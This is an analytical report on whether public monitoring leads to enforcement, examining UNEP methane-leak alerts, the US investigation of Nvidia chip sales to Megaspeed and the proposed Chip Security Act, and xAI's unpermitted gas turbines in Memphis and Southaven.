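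The expansion to coal mines and landfills would allow a cleaner test of whether alerts work. UNEP could choose half of the newly covered sources at random, alert their operators first, and check after a few months whether more of those leaks had stopped than in the other half. One drawback is that some operators would hear about their leaks later than necessary. Public data could also blur the result, because any company can look up the plumes that UNEP and Carbon Mapper publish.

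UNEP's totals have no comparison group of this kind. UNEP reports that countries with higher response rates also have more mitigation, but that is partly because it usually learns of a repair from a response. Turkmenistan also doesn't fit the pattern well, since it has one of the highest numbers of repairs but a response rate of 21%.

According to Spark Climate Solutions, the clearest evidence that methane measurements can lead to action comes from comparing places with different rules. One example is the gap MethaneSAT found between the Texas and New Mexico sides of the Permian Basin. That gap is better evidence about regulation than about alerts, and the two areas may also differ in their wells, pipelines and operators.

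World totals can't settle the question. IEA's *No sign that global energy-related methane emissions fell in 2025* might look like evidence that the alerts have failed, but the sources involved are too few to show up. The first 41 mitigated sources released 1.2 million tonnes in a little over three years, or roughly 0.36 million tonnes a year. Energy production and use emit just under 150 million:

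0.36 ÷ 150 ≈ 0.2%

The 41 sources make up a larger share of the leaks that satellites can detect. In 2024 satellites detected nearly 5 million tonnes of methane from very large oil and gas leaks, and the 41 sources would account for around 7% of that.

The 46 cases are evidence that alerts have caused some repairs, including a few large ones, but they don't give a reliable figure for the average effect of an alert. Alerts could have caused fewer than 46 repairs, because some would have happened anyway, or more, because some operators repair leaks without reporting them. Alerts can also prevent later leaks. One company in the Middle East got an alert during maintenance and afterward trained its staff to avoid such releases. The count wouldn't include any leaks this training prevented.

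### Laws that would make alerts binding

MARS can't force anyone to act. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a "super emitter" program that would legally require companies to respond when third parties report suspected large leaks found by remote sensing, but the agency is trying to abolish it. The Trump administration had already delayed the program until 2027, according to Offshore Engineer's *US Set to Roll Back Methane Leak Controls on Oil and Gas* (2026), a Reuters report.

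On October 27, 2026, the EPA proposed to rescind the program. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the agency cites legal concerns and questions whether the program is needed, since operators already have other ways to find large leaks. That may be true of well-run companies. The 2% response rate isn't evidence either way, because American operators had no duty to tell UNEP what they found.

Offshore Engineer reports that ending the super-emitter program would save $45 billion a year. The EPA's fact sheet gives $45 billion for the whole proposal and doesn't describe it as a yearly figure. The proposal also loosens rules on flaring, well sites and equipment, so ending the program alone would presumably save much less.

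The program remains in effect for now. The EPA extended the comment period to December 18, 2026, according to Inquisitr's *EPA adds 2 days to comment window on methane emissions proposal* (2026), so it has yet to make a final decision. New Mexico has meanwhile proposed its own version, which would let certified third parties report major leaks to the state. The Environmental Defense Fund welcomes the plan in *New Mexico proposes to strengthen methane rules and enhance super emitter program*. If New Mexico adopts it and Texas doesn't, researchers could measure what a legal duty adds, at least in one oil region.

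The European Union has gone further than the United States. The IEA lists it with Colombia and Nigeria among the governments that have adopted comprehensive methane regulations. Withers (2025), in *Super-warming methane gas is being tackled too slowly, UN says*, reports concerns that the EU might relax its rules to make it easier to import American liquefied natural gas. Investors with more than €4.5 trillion in assets urged it not to. Binding rules on imports could affect operators in countries that ignore MARS, because a company that wants to sell gas to Europe would have to care about its emissions even if its own government doesn't.

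### National inventories

Governments also report their total methane emissions in inventories, which they usually estimate by multiplying the amount of equipment or production by a standard emission factor. According to the Salata Institute's *An audit from orbit* (2026), satellite data suggest that some countries miscount, and better figures could help governments track the cuts they have promised. Showing that an inventory is probably wrong is easier than getting a government to change it, and MARS's count of repairs doesn't measure changes to inventories.

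Part of the problem is that many official figures are missing. New Energy World cites an estimate by Ember, an energy research group, that coal mines emitted 34.7 million tonnes of methane in 2023. Countries had not reported 89% of this to the UN's climate body for that year, mainly because they report infrequently. A satellite can find a large leak at a coal mine, but the finding can't be used to correct an official figure if the country hasn't reported one for that year.

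The United States is moving toward collecting fewer emissions figures that outsiders can check. About 8,200 large emitters have had to report their greenhouse gas emissions every year, and the EPA used their data to compile the national inventory. In February 2026 the agency postponed the reporting deadline to October, by which time it expected to have ended the requirement (Chemnick 2026, *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*). Without those reports, satellites could still detect a leak at a facility, but outsiders could no longer compare it with what the facility's owner had declared.

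## What enforcement followed reports of chip smuggling

US officials were investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, more than a year before a newspaper revealed the inquiry. In the Supermicro case, too, the government acted before the allegations became public. Reporting is more likely to have sustained the Megaspeed inquiry than to have started it, and it may now be helping a chip-tracking bill advance in Congress. Megaspeed denies breaking the law, and prosecutors had announced no charges against it by December 1, 2026.

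### Who knew about Megaspeed first

Megaspeed began as the overseas business of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company partly owned by the Chinese government, and was split off in 2023. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* revealed the American inquiry on October 9, 2025. According to the article, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology, worth nearly $2 billion, between June 2024 and June 2025. Most of the chips came from the American subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese company on the Entity List. Legal experts told the newspaper that this subsidiary could buy Nvidia chips freely because it counts as a US company.

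Officials had been busy for some time by then.

| Date | Event | Public since |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an inquiry into Megaspeed | October 2025 |
| September 2024 | A US official visits its data center in Malaysia | October 2025 |
| February 2025 | Singapore begins its own investigation | October 2025 |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for sales records | November 2026 |
| June 2025 | Nvidia stops selling to Megaspeed; US agents make an end-use check | November 2026 |
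| August 2025 | Nvidia's top lawyer emails the investigators | November 2026 |
| Late 2025 | Commerce pauses its work, according to unnamed officials | November 2026 |

The Department of Justice (2026) gave the dates for May and June 2025 in a joint statement with the Commerce Department on November 17, 2026. The two departments say Commerce's own monitoring prompted the inquiry. Outsiders can't check that, and officials may have read earlier articles about smuggling in general. But the *Times* can't have prompted the inquiry, because it described the inquiry as already active. Tom's Hardware reports that American officials noticed Megaspeed was importing more chips than its known data centers seemed able to hold. Bloomberg later published a similar comparison, so officials and reporters probably used much the same method.

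The visit in September 2024 added to the suspicion. Three people familiar with it told the *Times* that Nvidia equipment was still in boxes, which worried officials because a company can show chips to an inspector and then ship them elsewhere. The officials shared their concerns with Nvidia and authorities in Singapore and Malaysia.

Megaspeed bought about $1 billion of Nvidia technology in the three months from late June 2024 and roughly another $1 billion in the next nine months. So about half of the hardware in the *Times*'s records arrived after officials had raised the alarm.

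Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, a month after Commerce asked for the sales records. By late July the trade records showed no more deliveries of advanced chips. This was probably the most concrete consequence of the inquiry, and it came months before the *Times* article. However, YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) cites trade records of $4.8 billion in purchases between June 2024 and February 2026. If those dates are right, server makers may have kept delivering chips they had already bought from Nvidia.

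Also in June 2025, US agents and Singaporean police carried out an end-use check, an official visit to confirm that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be. They interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive. The joint statement doesn't include the result.

### Why the missing chips don't prove diversion

Bloomberg published the best-known numbers about Megaspeed. Using customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia, it found that the company had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, or around 136,000 GPUs, according to Thairath Online. Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference is the 50,000 chips that Epoch AI used in its smuggling estimate, and at the average import price they would be worth well over a billion dollars:

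$4.6 billion ÷ 136,000 ≈ $34,000 per chip

50,000 × $34,000 ≈ $1.7 billion

Some of these chips may have been waiting for installation. Most of the imports arrived over about 17 months, averaging 8,000 chips a month, so 50,000 chips are about six months of imports. CoreWeave has taken between a few weeks and three months to install its hardware. A three-month delay at Megaspeed would explain about 24,000 missing chips, or half the gap. It could explain more if the latest shipments were unusually large, which is plausible because over half of the imports were Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

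Megaspeed could also have put chips in a data center that Nvidia's staff didn't visit, or sold them lawfully to another company outside China. The import count also has errors. One customs entry from June 2024 lists $25.4 million of servers with H800 chips, and an analyst has to work out the number of chips from an abbreviated product description.

Nvidia, which made the other count, has an interest in finding the chips. According to Crypto News Navigator, Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had found no evidence of diversion. It has since said that it located "substantially" all of the chips. Even a complete count would not rule out diversion, because chips can leave a building after they are counted.

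Prosecutors might also have a case against Megaspeed if they could prove Chinese control, even if all 136,000 chips were still in Southeast Asia. The company rents capacity to Chinese companies such as Alibaba, which American rules allowed as long as the chips stayed outside China. But according to the *Times*, buying the chips would have been illegal if Megaspeed were still a Chinese subsidiary. Nvidia's compliance team had concluded that the company was wholly owned outside China, while C4ADS (2026) found a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China.

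The latest figure is larger but is weaker evidence of diversion. In December 2026, Reuters reported that Megaspeed had recorded $13.3 billion in contracts for restricted Nvidia hardware, according to AsiaOne's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026). That is nearly three times the known imports, but a contract can cover chips that never arrived, so the difference shouldn't be added to the 50,000.

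### Whether Nvidia's lawyer stopped the inquiry

On November 9, 2026, the *New York Times* reported that the Commerce Department had halted its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, contacted the agents running it. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes the account. In August 2025, Teter told the agents by email that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the case. The agents declined a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to keep handling the case strictly according to the rules. Some officials thought the contact broke procedure and could taint the case. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its investigation and took over the case.

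YAC News also reports that Teter phoned Kessler earlier in 2025. Weeks after that call, investigators were told to clear all contact with Nvidia through Kessler and, in a separate instruction, not to name Megaspeed in outside communications. Commerce has not said who gave the first instruction or whether either slowed the work.

According to the joint statement, Commerce investigated, made the end-use check and interviewed the chief executive, and the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation "following this enforcement action." The departments don't mention the emails or a pause. Nvidia says Teter contacted the government to provide information, understand the rules and help stop illegal shipments.

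In both versions, the case moved to the Justice Department and became a criminal case. Prosecutors can have ordinary reasons for asking another agency to step back, such as to avoid interviewing the same witnesses twice, so the pause alone doesn't show that anyone obstructed the inquiry. YAC News also points out that the order of events doesn't prove Teter's call caused the instruction.

But the joint statement doesn't address the central complaint that a company with a financial interest in the outcome got special access to the official supervising the investigators. It also explains little about the months between the June check and the end of 2025. President Trump said of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on November 16, "He might have delayed it," according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*. Megaspeed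 may not be the only example. In CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*, a source claims that smuggling cases "died inside Commerce" and that the department's investigators turned to the FBI.

Nearly all the evidence of interference comes from unnamed officials, some of whom may have disliked losing the case. This evidence makes a disruption at Commerce fairly believable, but it doesn't show that Nvidia ended the investigation, because the Justice Department was still pursuing it a year later.

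### What changed after publication

The first article about the inquiry had a quick but small effect. Four days after it appeared, Cotton (2025), a Republican senator, wrote to Lutnick and asked Commerce to investigate Megaspeed. His footnotes cite the *Times* article along with reports by the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Financial Times* and Reuters, which makes his letter the clearest document connecting press findings to a request for enforcement. But Commerce had already opened its inquiry the year before, as the *Times* article had reported.

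Singapore's police confirmed to Cherney, who was reporting on the letter for Reuters, that they were still investigating Megaspeed for suspected breaches of domestic law. The publicity evidently didn't keep the US Commerce Department's inquiry going. The *Times* had called that inquiry active in October 2025 but later reported that the work stopped suddenly late that year, as quoted in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026).

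The response in November 2026 was much larger, though chip smuggling was only part of the reason. Jensen Huang had admitted to a relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), whom American officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. Beijing rejects the accusation, and Jensen Huang says he did not believe she was a spy. *El Departamento de Justicia de EEUU citó a Nvidia como testigo* (Rivera, 2026) reports that he resigned on November 12 and that Nvidia's board reinstated him on November 23.

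Official action followed within weeks:

- On November 17 the two departments broke their usual silence about open investigations. They gave "inaccurate information circulating in public reporting" as one reason.
- By November 20 Democrats were looking into whether Nvidia's contacts with Commerce had influenced the inquiry, according to Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026).
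- On December 1 members of the House questioned Jensen Huang for more than 11 hours behind closed doors.
- On December 3 he testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that the committee authorized a subpoena for Lutnick in case he fails to appear voluntarily on December 17.

ABC News' *Nvidia subpoenaed by Justice Department in alleged AI chip smuggling probe* (2026) reported on December 2 that the Justice Department had also served Nvidia with subpoenas "in recent weeks." The subpoenas are more important for the criminal case than the hearings, because they can force a company to hand over records. Prosecutors are treating Nvidia as a witness, not a target.

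The department had taken over the case in 2025, so the timing suggests public attention sped it up. The subpoenas may instead have been a routine step that happened to come in the same month. Commerce had requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025, and prosecutors may have needed nothing more from the company until late 2026.

The best-supported effect of reporting is still that it keeps an inquiry going. Officials had published almost nothing about Megaspeed for two years. Eight days after the *Times* described the halt, they gave an account of their work, with dates, and promised to use "the full extent of the law" against any crimes, which would make it difficult to drop the case quietly.

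Chip tracking deserves only part of the credit. Bloomberg had reported the gap between imports and catalogued chips in late 2025, and the evidence in the *Times*'s first article was even older. The hearings came only after the reports about espionage, the relationship and the halted inquiry. The reporters who described the halt also relied on insiders, so public data alone would probably not have exposed it.

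### Supermicro and the other prosecutions

Federal prosecutors indicted Supermicro employees in March 2026 for allegedly diverting $2.5 billion of servers through a front company. The Justice Department also arrested a Supermicro executive, according to Epoch AI.

The Commerce Department had stopped shipments to the front company long before the indictment, so officials again knew before the public did. It is less clear what first drew their attention. Reuters had reported in April 2024 that Chinese organizations were acquiring restricted chips in servers made by Supermicro and others. Bloomberg's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (Gao and Hawkins, 2025) described an investigation into whether Supermicro and Dell servers sent to Malaysia contained barred chips. Either report could have given American investigators a lead, but similar server brands are weak evidence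 that the cases are connected.

Officials also had their own leads. TweakTown's *US government asks NVIDIA how its AI GPUs have ended up* reports that the US government asked Nvidia to find out how its chips were reaching China, and that Nvidia passed the request on to Dell and Supermicro. Such an audit could have led officials to the front company without reporters' help.

The case was still active in December 2026. AsiaOne, citing Bloomberg, reported that prosecutors wanted information from Nvidia about Megaspeed and the alleged diversion of Supermicro products. Supermicro says it is cooperating and that Megaspeed has never been its customer. If Megaspeed was never a customer, the two largest alleged cases involved separate supply chains.

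In their joint statement, the two departments count 17 people charged in six investigations of chip smuggling since Trump returned to office. They put the value of the semiconductors at "billions of dollars," most of which must come from the Supermicro case. They also report that total penalties in export control cases of all kinds are 18 times as high as under the previous administration. That total can depend on one or two very large fines, so it isn't a good measure of how many chip smugglers get caught.

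Some of these cases rely on private messages. Fortune (2026) describes a WeChat message from March 2024 in which a marketing executive allegedly looked for partners to move Nvidia chips to China and called the business "lucrative." *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* (Gerut, 2025) covers another prosecution. The first detailed public account of such cases is often in the court file.

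A US attorney publicly discussed Operation Gatekeeper in December 2025. Court documents from the case describe a $55.6 million order to Lenovo for 300 baseboards with 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s. A company called Fortune Global wired money to the buyer two days before the buyer paid Lenovo a deposit of the same amount. The Wire China took the case further by finding regulatory filings in which a supplier described Fortune Global as a subsidiary of a company called Shengda.

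After The Wire China emailed Shengda for comment during the same investigation, Fortune Global's website and Shengda's English site went offline. The reporters had an archived copy of Fortune Global's site, without which they would have lost some of their evidence. Investigators who had not yet copied the sites could have lost evidence too. Reporters have to ask for comment to be fair, so this risk is hard to avoid.

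### Singapore and Malaysia

Singapore began investigating Megaspeed and Alice Huang in February 2025, according to Greenwood and Cameron's *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*. The police suspected false declarations connected to server purchases, and the government says the case is unrelated to espionage. American officials had told Singapore about their concerns after the visit to Malaysia the previous September, so their warning is more likely than any article to have prompted the investigation.

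The police arrested nine people that month for allegedly making misleading claims about where servers with AI chips would end up. Several were Chinese-born executives of other technology companies. The three men in the $390 million server case were probably among them.

Singapore's Megaspeed investigation was still open in November 2026. Singaporean authorities now say that Alice Huang downplayed her role at the company, while Megaspeed says she left in August 2025 and denies breaking export rules (Constantin 2026, *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025*). Public Trust Tracker reports that Singapore also complained of receiving "limited information or assistance" after it asked the United States for help in September 2025. The request came shortly after Teter's emails and before Commerce stopped its own work, but the timing alone does not show that they are connected.

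In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring permits for all exports and transfers of Nvidia's AI chips. This was three months before the *Times* wrote about Megaspeed, and the United States had already been pressing both governments to police data center projects and smuggling networks. Earlier articles on smuggling may have contributed to that pressure, but diplomacy is the more direct explanation for the permit rule.

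The permits may also make prosecution easier. Malaysia has no general duty to enforce American law, but exporting chips without a Malaysian permit breaks a Malaysian rule. Malaysian officers made the seizure at Kuala Lumpur's airport less than a year after the country introduced the permits.

### A bill to check where chips are

The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way to show whether they have been diverted. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, before the first article on the Megaspeed inquiry and before the *Financial Times* investigation. Those reports could not have prompted the bill, but they came in time to help its supporters.

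The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. As quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), the bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. Commerce would decide whether to require software, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic inspections.

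The strictest option is a location check by "ping." A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the reply time limits how far away the chip can be:

Maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × reply time ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 kilometers away and can't be in mainland China. A slow reply proves much less, because busy networks add delays. The test also works only if the chip is switched on and connected.

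A test like this could have done much to settle the argument over Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. The weaker options would have helped less. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that a company's attestation could also count, and Nvidia had already declared several times that it saw no diversion at Megaspeed. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so an owner could prepare for them. This worry is reasonable given that officials found chips in boxes in Malaysia.

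The committee's text also seems not to cover chips that are already abroad and stay where they are. The rule would cover most of the hardware Megaspeed imported only if somebody moved or transferred it again.

One of the main disputes has been whether the tracking technology works. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." In November Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. *Tracking AI Chips*, an independent assessment of the methods and their costs by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes location checks as a key proposal for enforcing the controls.

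The bill gained support in stages. In July 2026, months before the scandal at Nvidia, lawmakers moved to add three export control measures aimed at China to the annual defense bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On December 3, the day of Huang's Senate testimony, Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott signaled support for the first time for a group of chip bills that committee members want in the final package (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Congress had not settled the final text.

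Scott's opening statement at the hearing suggests why. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records him referring to "troubling reports" of chips going to Chinese-owned companies and of Chinese developers using chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. He doesn't name the reports, and some may have come from the government. Still, he chairs a committee with influence over the bill, and on the day he moved toward supporting it, he gave published or official findings as a reason for acting. If the measures become law, it will be reasonable to say that reporting helped, but the July decision shows that they already had backers without it.

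### Nvidia's own checks

Nvidia told the *Times* in October 2025 that its staff had visited Megaspeed's facilities several times, most recently that week, and had found only a small commercial cloud company operating within the rules. Nvidia confirmed that Megaspeed had placed no orders for months but didn't explain why.

The joint statement later revealed that Nvidia had kept Megaspeed on its "no sell" list for about four months by the time it gave this answer. The company may have stopped sales as a precaution during a government inquiry that it was not free to discuss, so the listing doesn't prove that it believed the suspicions. But its answer was more reassuring than its sales policy justified, which is a good reason not to rely on a seller's public statements when estimating diversion.

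Nvidia has announced more checks since the scandal. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) lists a new chief compliance officer, a vice president of global intelligence and a board committee on national security and export controls. The company has also deployed a tool, Fleet Intelligence, to help detect smuggling. Huang told the senators that no company could stop smuggling alone, and he offered to share information with the government. He didn't say how many chips the tool covers or how many suspicious cases it has found, so outsiders can't yet judge whether it works better than the visits.

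In May 2025 he said there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips, but at the hearing he told Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it."

He was more careful about Megaspeed. In remarks prepared for the House on December 1, he said that to the best of his knowledge the company had not diverted chips to China, according to ABC News. In his Senate statement two days later, he wrote that he "did not believe" Megaspeed was diverting chips and that he had seen "recent media reports raising additional questions." He promised that Nvidia would keep investigating.

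## Whether exposure has changed how data centers are built

In 2025, aerial images showed that Elon Musk's xAI was running about twice as many gas turbines at its Memphis data center as the city's mayor had claimed. The turbines without permits were gone within months, though the company may have been about to remove them anyway. xAI then assembled a larger group of unpermitted turbines across the state line in Mississippi, and kept adding more after reporters photographed them and a civil rights group sued. There is no documented case of a developer changing the size or timing of a data center because an independent tracker had mapped it.

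### The turbines in Memphis

The Memphis Chamber of Commerce announced xAI's data center, now called Colossus 1, in June 2024, after local officials had negotiated with the company in private for months. The local utility couldn't supply enough power in time, so xAI brought in gas turbines. Neighbors noticed them first, according to *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, a timeline by the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC). SELC represents opponents of the project in court, so its dates are more reliable than its account of causes. In August 2024, SELC asked the county health department for the site's air permits, and the department found none.

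xAI applied for a permit in January 2025, but only for 15 turbines. That April, SELC published aerial photographs showing 35. Data Center Dynamics reports SELC's estimate that they had a combined capacity of 422 megawatts, about the same as a utility's gas plant in a nearby town. Mayor Paul Young replied that only 15 were running.

A photograph can't settle that, because a turbine looks the same whether it is on or off. SELC therefore commissioned a second flight with a thermal camera, and 33 of the 35 turbines were giving off heat, according to DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows*. If all the turbines were the same size, the difference would be large:

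15 running: 422 × 15 ÷ 35 ≈ 181 megawatts

33 running: 422 × 33 ÷ 35 ≈ 398 megawatts

The thermal images were strong evidence against the mayor's claim. A turbine stays warm for a while after it stops, but 18 turbines are unlikely to have all shut down just before the plane arrived. The images don't show how hard the turbines were working.

SELC also cites a study based on NASA data that found 3% more nitrogen dioxide, a gas that contributes to smog, after xAI arrived. A change that small could also come from weather or traffic, so it is much weaker evidence about the turbines than the thermal images are.

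On June 17, 2025, SELC sent xAI a notice of intent to sue on behalf of the NAACP, the civil rights organization. SELC reports that xAI then removed all the unpermitted turbines, but the threat of a lawsuit may not have been the reason. When the NAACP announced the notice, it cited new satellite images and acknowledged that xAI had already begun removing turbines.

xAI had another reason to remove the turbines. It had argued that generators on site for less than a year needed no permit, and local health officials agreed, according to E&E News' *EPA pokes Musk over using unpermitted turbines for AI*. xAI had started installing turbines in June 2024, so the year was running out when the notice arrived. The images and the threat of a lawsuit probably made it riskier to keep the turbines past a year, but xAI might have removed them that summer without either.

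The images had no visible effect on the permit. On July 2 the health department approved 15 turbines, the number xAI had requested before the photographs came out, and accepted that temporary turbines could run without permits. SELC appealed on behalf of two groups. In December the county's air pollution board dismissed the appeals as moot, meaning there was no longer a live dispute to decide.

### A larger fleet in Southaven

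Two weeks after the Memphis permit, an xAI affiliate called MZX Tech bought a former power plant site in Southaven, Mississippi. The site is just across the state line from Colossus 2, xAI's second and much larger data center. xAI may have wanted a different regulator, but it also needed a lot of power near the new buildings.

That July, the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) told xAI that the Southaven turbines would need no permits. It considered them mobile because they sat on trailers, and temporary because each would stay less than 12 months.

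In late January 2026 the nonprofit newsroom Floodlight flew a drone with a thermal camera over the site. Floodlight's *A different set of rules* reports that 27 turbines were parked there and 15 were running. A former head of air enforcement at the EPA reviewed the images and said the operation violated the law. MDEQ didn't dispute that the turbines were running but said they were exempt.

The images were less useful in Southaven than in Memphis, where officials had disputed the facts. The disagreement in Southaven was about whether a turbine on a trailer counts as a vehicle or a power plant, which images cannot settle. The turbine fleet continued to grow.

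| Date in 2026 | Turbines in Southaven | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Late January | 27, with 15 running | Floodlight's drone images |
| April | At least 27 (at least 495 megawatts) | The NAACP's lawsuit |
| Mid-May | 57 | *WIRED*, as cited by Gizmodo |
| July 14 | 59 | Regulators' emails |
| July | 69 (about 1,775 megawatts) | Count by state regulators |
| August 31 | 11 switched off | Company post on X |

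The later and larger turbine counts came mostly from documents. *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) used regulators' emails, and *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* (Gaffney) reports the regulators' own count of 69. (SpaceX bought xAI in 2026 and renamed the business SpaceXAI.) A count from one flight goes out of date quickly at a site that can gain dozens of turbines in a few months, but the regulator can ask the company how many it has.

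In an agreed order with MZX Tech on July 30, 2026, the state regulator, MDEQ, set a retirement date for each of the company's existing temporary turbines. The order barred the company from adding mobile turbines after July 15 and required a report every two weeks on which had been switched off. The company also had to start emissions tests on 14 of the turbines within 60 days. *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility* (Bennett, 2026) reports that by August 31 the company said it had powered down 11 turbines.

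The state needed some new arrangement with or without publicity, because the order came a year and a day after MDEQ's July 29, 2025 letter granting the 12-month exemption. The timing might still suggest a response to publicity, since the cutoff for new turbines fell one day after Stanciuc's article. But the order was lenient, letting 13 turbines run past their original deadline, three of them by up to five months, according to News From The States.

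The company had also been planning to replace the temporary turbines. In January it applied for a permit for 41 permanent ones, which MDEQ approved in March, three weeks after a hearing at which nobody spoke in favor. The Memphis Flyer quotes the company as saying that this 1.2-gigawatt plant will take over and all the temporary turbines will be gone by July 2027. Environmental groups told the Memphis Flyer that the order allows another year of illegal pollution.

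### The lawsuit and the federal rules

The NAACP sued xAI and MZX Tech on April 14, 2026, under the Clean Air Act, which lets private groups sue polluters. The complaint (NAACP, 2026) describes 27 turbines installed without an air permit between August and December 2025. In May, the NAACP asked for an injunction to stop the turbines while the case continued, and xAI kept adding more, according to Gizmodo.

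The possible fines help explain why. Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, gives a maximum of $124,426 a day for each violation. If a court counted every one of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the total would be:

27 × $124,426 ≈ $3.4 million per day

Cleanview, the energy data firm, estimates that AI data centers can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, as Gaffney reports. At the lower figure, 495 megawatts would bring in:

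495 × $10 million ÷ 365 ≈ $13.6 million per day

This figure is revenue, not profit, and some of the turbines may be spares. Still, even the largest fine would equal only about a quarter of that revenue. An injunction would cost xAI far more because it could cut off the power. The company told the court that a shutdown would significantly disrupt its AI services, according to an article on Webull.

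Federal and state officials took xAI's side. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reports that Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, warned of "immediate and substantial disruption to the state's economy" and pointed to xAI's $20 billion investment. A Pentagon official said the US military had used xAI's Grok model in recent attacks on Iran. In June the Justice Department asked to join the case and asked the court to end it.

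Judge Debra Brown ruled on October 19 that the government could join the suit but could not end it by itself. The government had tried to appeal before she ruled, and the appeals court refused to put the case on hold, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). On October 30, Brown also rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case. She accepted that MDEQ had told xAI the turbines were exempt but said the court wasn't bound by that view. She wrote that the plant is not a mobile source under the federal rules that Mississippi has adopted.

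This is the most serious legal setback xAI has had over the turbines, and it depended on what the rules mean rather than on how many turbines anyone had photographed. It has not yet changed the plant, and Brown has not decided whether xAI broke the law. The court had scheduled a hearing on the injunction for August 24, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, but no ruling on the injunction had been reported by early November.

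The EPA's January 2026 rule for gas turbines is often described as a victory for the campaign, and SELC says it refuted the idea of a "loophole" for temporary turbines. When the EPA issued the rule, it did warn that exempting such turbines could leave them with no emission standards. But the EPA's *New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026) also describes a new category for temporary turbines. These turbines can stay in place for up to 24 months with much less monitoring and paperwork if they meet a limit on nitrogen oxides. An owner can't extend that period by replacing one temporary turbine with another.

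The rule could later help companies like xAI. It exempts portable turbines that the EPA regulates as "nonroad engines," the category for movable machinery. Trinity Consultants' *EPA Finalizes NSPS KKKKa* explains that nobody can use this exemption until the agency writes emission standards for such turbines. If it does, the turbines could also be exempt from the permits required for new pollution sources, according to the law firm Clark Hill.

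The photographs probably didn't cause the rule. The Clean Air Act requires a review of these standards every eight years, and the EPA had last revised them in 2006. The new standards cover turbines built after the EPA proposed them on December 13, 2024, almost four months before SELC published its first aerial images.

Colossus 2 grew throughout the dispute and by late November was the largest site in Epoch AI's database. It passed 1 gigawatt later than Epoch AI had forecast, but the other sites in that forecast were late too, so the delay is poor evidence that the campaign slowed construction.

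### Local votes

On November 3, 2026, American voters voted against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026), from the news outlet Capital B, reports that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

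People can learn about most of these problems without a satellite. In Southaven, noise complaints in November 2025 were the first public sign that turbines were running, about two months before Floodlight's drone flight. Gaffney describes a constant noise, like a plane that takes off and never leaves, which a $7 million sound wall does little to reduce.

Memphis is the best example of images informing a local campaign. The day after SELC's thermal flight, hundreds of people attended a hearing on the permit, though many would surely have come anyway. Everyone who commented opposed the permit. The campaign's clearest success with local politicians came that August, when the city council set aside 25% of the tax revenue from xAI for the communities closest to its facilities. This gave residents some compensation but did not restrict the data center.

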